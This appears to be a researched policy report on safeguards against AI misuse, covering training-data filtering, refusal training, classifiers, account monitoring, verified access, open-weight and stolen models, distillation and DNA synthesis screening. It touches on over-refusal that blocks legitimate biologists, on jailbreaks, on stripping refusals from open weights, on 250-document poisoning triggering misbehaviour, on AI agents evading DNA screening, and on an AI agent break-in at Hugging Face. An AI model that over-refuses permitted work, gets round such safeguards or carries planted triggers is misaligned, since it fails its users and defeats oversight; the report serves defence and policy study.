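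The cause of the mistake is much less clear. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the strike on the school to human error and outdated information. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation into the unreleased Pentagon review. Its headline overstates the findings,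 which include overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An outdated record can mislead a person or a program, and faster planning leaves less time for anyone to notice. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also argues that AI may amplify existing failures without having created the bad intelligence. But no public evidence shows that a slower process would have caught the error. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

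Maven's accuracy is a separate concern. Air Force Times quotes Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures are old, and they have little bearing on Minab if the fault lay in records that listed a school as part of a base, because better object recognition might not have corrected that error.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported at the time that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If that is correct, Anthropic knew less about any use of Claude in the strike than about its use in the dating apps, where the company could count the personas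 and read samples of their conversations.

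## Safeguards in the model and the service

A company that runs its own AI service can intervene at several points between a request and an answer. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute GovAI, covers five practices that developers use against criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and training it to refuse harmful requests, and they change the service around it by monitoring use and controlling access. They also test models before release to help decide on release conditions and the other safeguards.

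The table follows a request through the system, with monitoring split into checks on single exchanges and checks on accounts.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What the developer or program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Documents collected for training | Whether the model learns from each one |
| Refusal training | Example requests, with good and bad answers | How the model tends to respond |
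| Classifiers | A request, an answer or both | Whether the user gets the answer |
| Account monitoring | Activity over days or months | Whether to warn, restrict or ban the user |
| Verified access | Evidence of who the user is and what the work is for | Which abilities the user can reach |

Someone who asks a chatbot how a certain virus escapes the immune system could be a student, a vaccine researcher or somebody who wants to make the virus more dangerous. The developer first influenced the chatbot's answer months before the request, when it chose the model's training data.

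### Filtering the training data

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes several kinds of filter for training data. Some discard every document that contains particular terms. Others are models trained to detect subtler signs that a text would teach something dangerous. The general-purpose model never trains on the discarded documents, so it learns fewer dangerous things that a jailbreak could extract.

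This makes filtering harder to undo than refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced language models that lacked that knowledge and resisted attempts to train it back in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a few hundred steps of further training can restore an ability that a developer suppressed after the initial training, while undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation. It also cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have, so the trend may not continue.

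However, filters miss some dangerous documents. A filter that finds 99% of 100,000 still leaves 1,000 in the training data. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. That research was about sabotage, but it suggests that a small number of leftover documents could matter. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining harmless sources, such as general chemistry and unrelated methods of optimisation.

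Users can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a document into the conversation, and an agent with web access might find it without their help. Filtering therefore protects best against people who would not know what to look for.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that it removes useful knowledge. A model trained without material on how viruses evade immunity would be a poor assistant to vaccine researchers. The loss would be even greater in computer security, because programming is one of the most valuable uses of these models. Filtering seems best suited to narrow subjects that few legitimate users ask about.

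Filtering training data works better for keeping out harmful knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier studies in which developers filtered out toxic text and then trained the models to be safe. Some of these models were easier to manipulate than models trained on the toxic text. One suggested explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably.

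Developers cannot easily correct a bad filter either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with training data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. It suggests that tools that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples could help developers choose what to remove. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members were relying more on safeguards they could apply after release, which they found easier to implement and assess.

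### Training the model to refuse

If the model did learn how the virus escapes the immune system, its training also affects whether it will explain this. Developers train it to imitate suitable responses to example requests, including refusals. They also reward it for answers that people or other AI models rate highly. In adversarial training, they collect inputs that have got past its refusals and train it to resist them.

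Training adjusts the model's weights so that it is likely to refuse certain kinds of request, but doesn't give it a list of banned subjects to consult. The model may not refuse an unusual request that doesn't fit the pattern it learned.

Average results can look much better than results against a determined attacker, because the average covers many ordinary requests while an attacker looks for the exceptions. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%. Users still jailbroke the model within a day of its release.

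Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on new models succeeded slightly less often over time in the figures developers reported up to mid-2025. But an attacker who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 7% would be enough to produce that result.

Amazon's study of weapons planning, described earlier, shows how hard it can be to attribute an improvement to one safeguard. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon trained the model to refuse the kinds of help it had given and also updated the content moderation system. The model passed the retest after both changes, so the result supports the combination but does not show how much the refusal training contributed.

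Refusal training can't be applied to every kind of model. Specialised biological models work on data such as protein sequences, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request. Their developers have to rely more on controlling the data, the weights and who can use the model.

Training can also make a model refuse too often. If most of the training examples about viruses end in a refusal, the model may refuse to help students and vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

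### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a program separate from the model, so it can stop an exchange that the model would have allowed. It reads the request, the answer or both, and typically produces a score for how likely the content is to be harmful. The developer chooses the score at which the service stops the exchange. A lower threshold stops more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones.

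Checking the model's answers as well as users' requests helps because attackers can disguise their requests, but an answer that is useful to them must still contain the dangerous information in some form.

The simplest classifiers check for keywords. Others are language models that are either given instructions on what to look for or specially trained for the task. Classifiers called probes check the model's internal calculations for signs of a harmful exchange. The Frontier Model Forum notes that specially trained classifiers can have their own weaknesses and can slow the response.

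Anthropic's changes to Claude Fable 5 show how much it matters where classifiers draw the line between harmless and risky questions. When a biology classifier flags a request, the service downgrades its response instead of letting Fable 5 handle it as usual. In August 2026 the company adjusted the classifiers to draw this line more accurately. IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) reports that this cut downgrades on biology questions by 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 still restricts professional biological research and drug development, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) lists virology and toxicology among the subjects that remain off limits.

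If the new classifiers catch as many dangerous requests as the old ones, most of the old ones' interruptions had no benefit. But fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the new classifiers don't miss more dangerous requests, which the 85% figure doesn't measure.

Classifiers can also fail because they are switched off. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than it would have been for the same number of exchanges with the public. But testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the failure, because they weren't checking those exchanges.

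Determined testers still defeat many safeguards, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) finds that their strength varies substantially between companies and between subjects.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check of the flagged conversations keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

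| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the service | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | About 10 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 9 | About 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real after the first stage, because the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand and there are ten million harmless conversations for every dangerous one. If a person needed half an hour to review each alarm, 100,000 alarms would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 people.

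The second check reduces the reviewers' work to about 500 hours, and about one in a hundred of the remaining alarms is real. This check can be slower and more expensive than the first because it runs on 100,000 conversations instead of 100 million. It could be a larger model that reads the whole conversation. But adding it lowers the share of dangerous conversations that the whole system catches from 99% to 94%.

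The example assumes that the second check is accurate on the conversations the first one got wrong. If both were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. A second check that still flagged 20% of the false alarms would leave 20,000 for people to review.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a mild response. Withholding one answer briefly inconveniences a harmless user, whereas banning everyone flagged by the first classifier would punish about 10,000 innocent people for each guilty one. Developers therefore have good reason to collect more evidence before taking serious action against a user.

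### Monitoring accounts over time

Much of that evidence comes from what a user does over time. The student may ask about immune escape once, while someone else may return every day with new versions of a question the service has blocked. Monitoring systems look for patterns such as repeated probing for sensitive information or attempts to get round the filters. They can flag a user even if no single request would trigger a classifier.

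The developer then decides how to respond. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them. The policy also covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers and other companies' products. These users can be harder to monitor, because the developer may know the business that sells the product but not the person using it.

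The strongest public evidence for monitoring comes from cases that developers have disclosed, including Anthropic's five biology cases. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel finds the biology cases encouraging because Anthropic disrupted the activity each time, improved its defences and, when appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. He concludes that the risks remain manageable. The cases show that monitoring can work, but nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed, so its success rate is unknown.

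Attackers are harder to notice when they spread their work over several accounts. They can also return under a new name after a ban, as the operator of the covert platform for life scientists did within days. If they divide a project between companies, each company sees only part of it unless the companies share what they know.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and to detect a plot that develops slowly, a company has to keep some record of these conversations. As a partial remedy, Clifford suggests producing reports on general patterns of misuse without having staff read individuals' data. These reports help a company learn what attackers are trying, but the company will eventually have to look at particular accounts to ban the right ones.

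These safeguards can also be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares how hard each kind of control would be to repurpose. Changing what a model learns in its initial training takes enormous resources and access to the whole training process. Controls applied while the model is running are easy to change and need little computing power. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents could soon block questions about a protest if the company or a government changed the filter's instructions.

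The Frontier Model Forum's experimental ideas include secretly slowing the service down for suspected attackers or giving them useless answers, instead of refusing their requests. Attackers might then waste time instead of looking for a way around the block. But if most suspects are innocent, as in the example above, the service would mostly mislead honest people, some of whom might act on a false answer about a dangerous substance.

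### Why intent is hard to read

A harmful project can consist entirely of innocent-looking requests. Someone planning to defraud a bank's customers might ask for a polite letter about a change of account details, then a web page with a payment form, then a translation of both into Polish. Thousands of businesses need the same things every day, so a classifier that examines each request separately has no basis for flagging any of them.

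Reading the requests together helps, but the benefit is limited because legitimate users often ask the same set of questions. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and a certain kind of question is three times as common among attackers as among everyone else. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 3 in 10 million. Eight would raise it to about 1 in 1,500 if each were independent evidence. In practice, an honest virologist who asks one of them is likely to ask the other seven too. If the eight amount to only two independent pieces of evidence, the chance is 9 in 10 million.

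Legitimate work can look alarming. A hospital's security team may ask for a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw in its software because it needs to know whether an intruder could do so. In biology, a vaccine researcher's questions about immune escape may be more detailed than an incompetent attacker's, and so look more dangerous.

A user's explanation for a request is useful evidence only if somebody checks it, because anyone can claim to work at a hospital. Even a true explanation may not show whether the request is safe, as with the scientists in Anthropic's records who belonged to real institutions and had plausible medical aims.

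### The cost of refusing researchers

False alarms mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack. In the example with 100 million conversations, suppose that one million are about professional biology and that these account for 90,000 of the 100,000 false alarms. The classifier then interrupts 9% of the biologists' conversations, compared with about 0.01% of everyone else's. A biologist who has 20 conversations a week would be interrupted almost twice a week, even though the overall false alarm rate is only 0.1%.

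Some of the legitimate work that safeguards block protects people against the same threats. If a classifier stops a vaccine researcher from analysing a new strain, or a security team from testing a hospital's network, the refusal reduces safety as well as convenience. These refusals do more harm as models improve, because people lose more when they can't use a more capable assistant.

Overly strict filters may also drive honest users to services with weaker safeguards, such as the covert platform that redirected requests Claude would refuse. If a scientist moves to such a service for ordinary work, the company they left can no longer monitor their use, so it loses a chance that it might notice a dangerous project.

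### Access for verified users

Developers can relax the filters for people they have reason to trust. An applicant might submit an identity document, proof that they work at a recognised institution and a description of their project. The developer then decides which model the applicant can use and which restrictions to lift, while the public keeps the more limited version.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026, announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. The company argues that people who defend against biological threats should get a meaningful advantage from advanced AI. Its Daybreak programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing apply similar reasoning to computer security.

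Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group and admitting more people as they gain confidence in the safeguards. They can block connections from countries under sanctions, but users can disguise their location, and location is only a crude indicator of who is dangerous.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most important of these safeguards because it determines whether the others can be enforced. A company can't monitor or ban someone who runs the model on their own computer. This is a good reason to keep control of a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that identity checks stop many attacks. Criminals can use stolen identities, and a verified scientist may have bad intentions or work with a careless colleague who has the password.

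Suppose, in the same example, that verified users account for 80% of the professional biology conversations and the service exempts them from the classifier. False alarms among biologists fall from 90,000 to 18,000, and the total falls from 100,000 to 28,000. The exemption doesn't help unverified biologists, who still have 9% of their conversations interrupted. If one of the ten dangerous conversations comes from a verified user, the classifier now misses it, so the service still needs to monitor verified users.

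Those left out are likely to include independent researchers, small firms and scientists at institutions the developer doesn't know. Some people also have good reasons to remain anonymous. Verified users give up privacy, because the company can connect their questions to their legal names, and they may have to wait for approval when their work is urgent. A developer can reduce these problems by asking for less evidence where the possible harm is smaller. A student should not need a passport to get an explanation of immune escape, but the developer might reasonably ask for much more evidence from someone who wants help redesigning a virus.

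Governments have also decided who counts as trusted. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both models offline only days after unveiling them. About two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. It called this step temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

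An executive order signed that month set up a framework, described as voluntary for developers, under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This delay gives officials time to look for dangers and may give selected defenders a head start, but everyone else has to wait, including defenders who were not selected. The ban on foreign nationals was cruder, since it would have excluded a hospital's security team in France while leaving an American criminal eligible.

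## Published, stolen and copied models

Governments and companies can decide who uses Claude or GPT-6.2 because every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners control. They have no such power over anyone who has a copy of the weights, which a developer may publish or a thief may steal. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without the weights by training another model on the original's answers.

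### What stops working

Someone who runs a model on their own computers needs no account, so the developer can't ban them by closing one. The developer also can't monitor their requests, because it never receives them, and the user can leave out the classifiers. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing a highly capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

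A model's refusals are trained into its weights, so copies keep them, but anyone with the weights can train them out. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but too inconsistently to hinder the testers. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to their own work, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Standard tests often miss the change.

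A developer that plans to publish a model should therefore test it with the refusals removed. The AI company Thinking Machines did this before it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes training versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then running them on its tests for weapons and hacking. These versions did no better than open-weight models that people could already download.

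### Knowledge the model never had

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data is the protection most likely to survive a model's publication. Anyone who obtains the model has to teach it the missing knowledge, and in the experiments described earlier this was much harder than removing refusals.

Thinking Machines considers filtering most likely to work in biology. Much of what biologists know consists of experimental results, such as which conditions worked, that a model can't easily deduce from general principles. But the company treats filtering's effectiveness there as an open question, because a capable model might still infer what the filter removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

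### The lag as a deadline

The most capable models are still closed, and researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match them. The latest general estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months between January and May 2026.

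For hacking, the lag may be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, comparable to closed models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so on those tests it was about six months behind overall and only four on hacking.

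The models that trail the leaders are also cheaper to use. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The lag gives defenders a limited time to prepare. OpenAI's two Astra models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, by 1 December 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one of them will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027, with no developer monitoring its use. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment would not finish in time. The date is only a projection, because AISI warns that the lag measured so far may not predict how soon open-weight developers repeat the unusually large jumps of spring 2026. An attacker who wants to run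 the model at home may also have to wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the leading models.

Some flaws give defenders much less time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

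### Judging a release by marginal risk

A developer can argue that publishing its model adds little danger if similar models are already available. The company Reflection made this argument for Beam, its first open-weight model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The report rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, which means the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models.

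As part of the biological assessment, Reflection ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without being told which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, using only their assigned model. Nobody did laboratory work. A specialist graded the plans using a scoring system from Nemesys Insights, the firm that also worked on Amazon's much larger study.

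| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Kimi K3 looks far more dangerous on average mainly because one of its users scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that user, the Kimi K3 average falls to about 1.1. Otherwise, the number of people who scored above zero differs by only one between the groups, which could easily be chance. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

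It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support this because it had no group working without AI as a baseline for measuring uplift. The groups were also too small to rule out a worrying success rate. Even if none of ten people produces a workable plan, the true rate among similar people could be as high as one in four.

Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low score. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection gave the participants a pre-launch version of Beam, and its account of the trial mentions no attempt to remove the refusals. An attacker who downloads the weights could remove the refusals.

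Beam seems to have the relevant knowledge. It scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, though four others were within a point or so. Reflection says it filtered the initial training data for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and is leaving filters for particular harms to future models. It says separately that it excluded material on carrying out cyberattacks. Beam's protection against misuse in biology is therefore mostly the kind that is easiest to remove.

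None of this shows that Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3. Beam ranked in the middle or lower on most of the other biological tests, and the two models' pathogen scores were almost the same. If Kimi K3 is the right comparison, "Limited" may well be the right rating.

### How the baseline rises

It is harder to say whether this is the right comparison. It makes sense for Reflection's own decision, because Kimi K3 was already available. But it becomes a problem when every developer reasons this way, because each new model can become part of the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open-weight models of its day, Reflection included Inkling among the models it compared with Beam, and Reflection is already training a larger successor.

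If no new model were more dangerous than the worst one already available, the total risk from the strongest model would not rise, but small trials can't ensure this. In a hypothetical example, an old model enables 10% of novices to write a workable plan and a new one enables 20%. In a trial with ten people per group, the new model would appear no more dangerous than the old one about 38% of the time. Several such increases could compound, as in the earlier example of successive releases, while every assessment reported no material change.

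The rule also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. CFG points out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. A careful company can then truthfully say that its model adds nothing. A fixed baseline would show the total increase, but developers would also have to decide in advance how much total uplift is too much.

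### The case for publishing

Many benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control. An organisation can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. This independence looked more valuable after June 2026, when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline days after launch because of a US government order. Competition also lowers prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

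The privacy benefit depends on who runs the model. Anthropic's September 2026 report found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. Some contained sensitive company data. Customers who had downloaded Kimi and run it themselves would not have had their requests forwarded.

Open models also help safety research. Thinking Machines argues that researchers understand how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open models. Defenders can also adapt the models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the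 article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Releasing in stages

Opponents of immediate publication mostly want to delay or limit it rather than ban it. Thinking Machines proposes a staged release in which developers publish the model last, and only if the evidence supports it. Before that, customers could retrain a copy that stays on the developer's computers. This makes misuse easier than ordinary chatbot access does, but the developer can still watch for it and cut people off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favor the idea. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

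CFG likewise wants developers to open their models in proportion to demonstrated safety. The proposal's main weakness is that it needs other developers to cooperate, because one company's delay achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equivalent model.

The strength of each case depends on the model. Mozilla's examples of the benefits of openness include speech software for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Neither needs a model that can break into a company's computers, so delaying the release of the most dangerous models by a year would do such projects little harm. Safety researchers and defenders do need recent models, but they could get some of the benefit through vetted access. There is much less reason to delay the release of a model well behind those already published.

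### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model gets it without any lag. Stolen weights are worse for the developer than the stolen access keys described earlier, because the developer can cancel a key but cannot revoke a copy of the weights. Stolen weights may spread less widely than published ones, since a state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it to itself. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model, and export controls can make those harder to get.

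A model's weights are large, which makes them slightly harder to steal. Beam has about 501 billion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. If a company limited a connection to, for example, 5 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, a thief would need about 100 days to copy the model through it. But an insider with physical access might be able to copy the model without using the connection.

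In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights, defined by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The levels have become a common reference point, and some safety frameworks specify at least level 3, which would still leave the weights exposed to the states most likely to want them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protection of the weights among the features that twelve developers' policies share, but these policies are commitments and don't prove that the weights are protected. Outsiders have difficulty checking, partly because a company that described its defences in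 full would help thieves.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The student can gain many of the teacher's abilities for a fraction of the cost, though it does not become an exact copy. It learns more if it is also trained on the reasoning that led to each answer.

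Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has disrupted covert distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. The largest was by Alibaba, which Anthropic says collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't inspect its records, but The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has made a similar accusation, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model.

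Distillation does not pass the teacher model's safeguards to the student. Account bans and classifiers are part of the teacher's service, and a student trained mainly on coding answers has few refusals to imitate. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but the result supports the worry that better general reasoning can partly make up for knowledge filtered out of the training data.

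Safeguards on the teacher can still limit what the student learns. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. Strict safeguards on one model may therefore only lead copiers to use other models.

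Anthropic now looks for accounts that belong to the same organisation, blocks requests that its classifiers identify as distillation, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. The summary is less useful for training another model, but honest users also see less of how Claude reached an answer.

Distillation also affects decisions about open release. Eight of the twelve models that Reflection compared with Beam came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, four companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. If distillation made those models more capable, it raised the baseline that Beam was compared with, even though Anthropic never published Claude's weights.

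## Defences outside the model and how layers combine

Someone who runs a downloaded or stolen model on their own computer escapes the developer's monitoring, but still has to act in the physical world or the financial system. A would-be bioterrorist needs biological material, and a fraudster needs a way to receive money. Defences at these points work whichever model the attacker used. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They recommend complementing these controls by adapting society to advanced AI.

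### How suppliers check DNA orders

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, whose sequence, or order, carries genetic instructions. A laboratory can buy DNA with a chosen sequence online from a company that synthesises it, or make it on a benchtop machine. An AI model can design a sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore describes synthesis as a critical control point between digital design and physical biology.

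Researchers showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations responded in the mid-2000s by developing screening software, which DNA companies used voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

The software compares each order with a database of known sequences. Under the 2024 US framework, as described by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an order was "of concern" if its closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The exception is necessary because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.

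Suppliers have disagreed about how much of the screening to leave to software. Under earlier federal guidance, software flagged an order based only on its best match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) instead had a person assess the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Human review costs more, but a reviewer can notice a worrying second match that the automatic rule would not flag.

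A match doesn't prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers order parts of dangerous viruses too. The supplier therefore also has to check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

Screening against control lists misses dangerous sequences that aren't on them. The US health department's guidance, HHS (2023), recommends extending screening to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as knowledge and methods improve. AI makes this more urgent because it can design proteins that work like natural ones but have different sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a harmless example in which AI-designed enzymes worked about as well as natural ones, though some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with them. Screening software that looks for similar sequences could miss a toxin redesigned to the same degree. In one benchmark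 the review describes, every AI agent tested did better than the median expert at evading screening. But no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works in the laboratory.

AI developers could help suppliers by marking what their tools produce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier can use a watermark to link an order to a particular tool, but the absence of one proves little, because users may be able to remove the marking step from open-source tools. One survey found that 61.5% of the biological AI tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

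### The US policy of November 2026

The White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It replaces the 2024 framework, which a presidential order of May 2025 had told agencies to revise or replace, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from suppliers on an approved list. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

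NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what an approved supplier must do. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

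The main change from the 2024 framework is that someone other than the supplier will check the screening. Suppliers previously mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks, while the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

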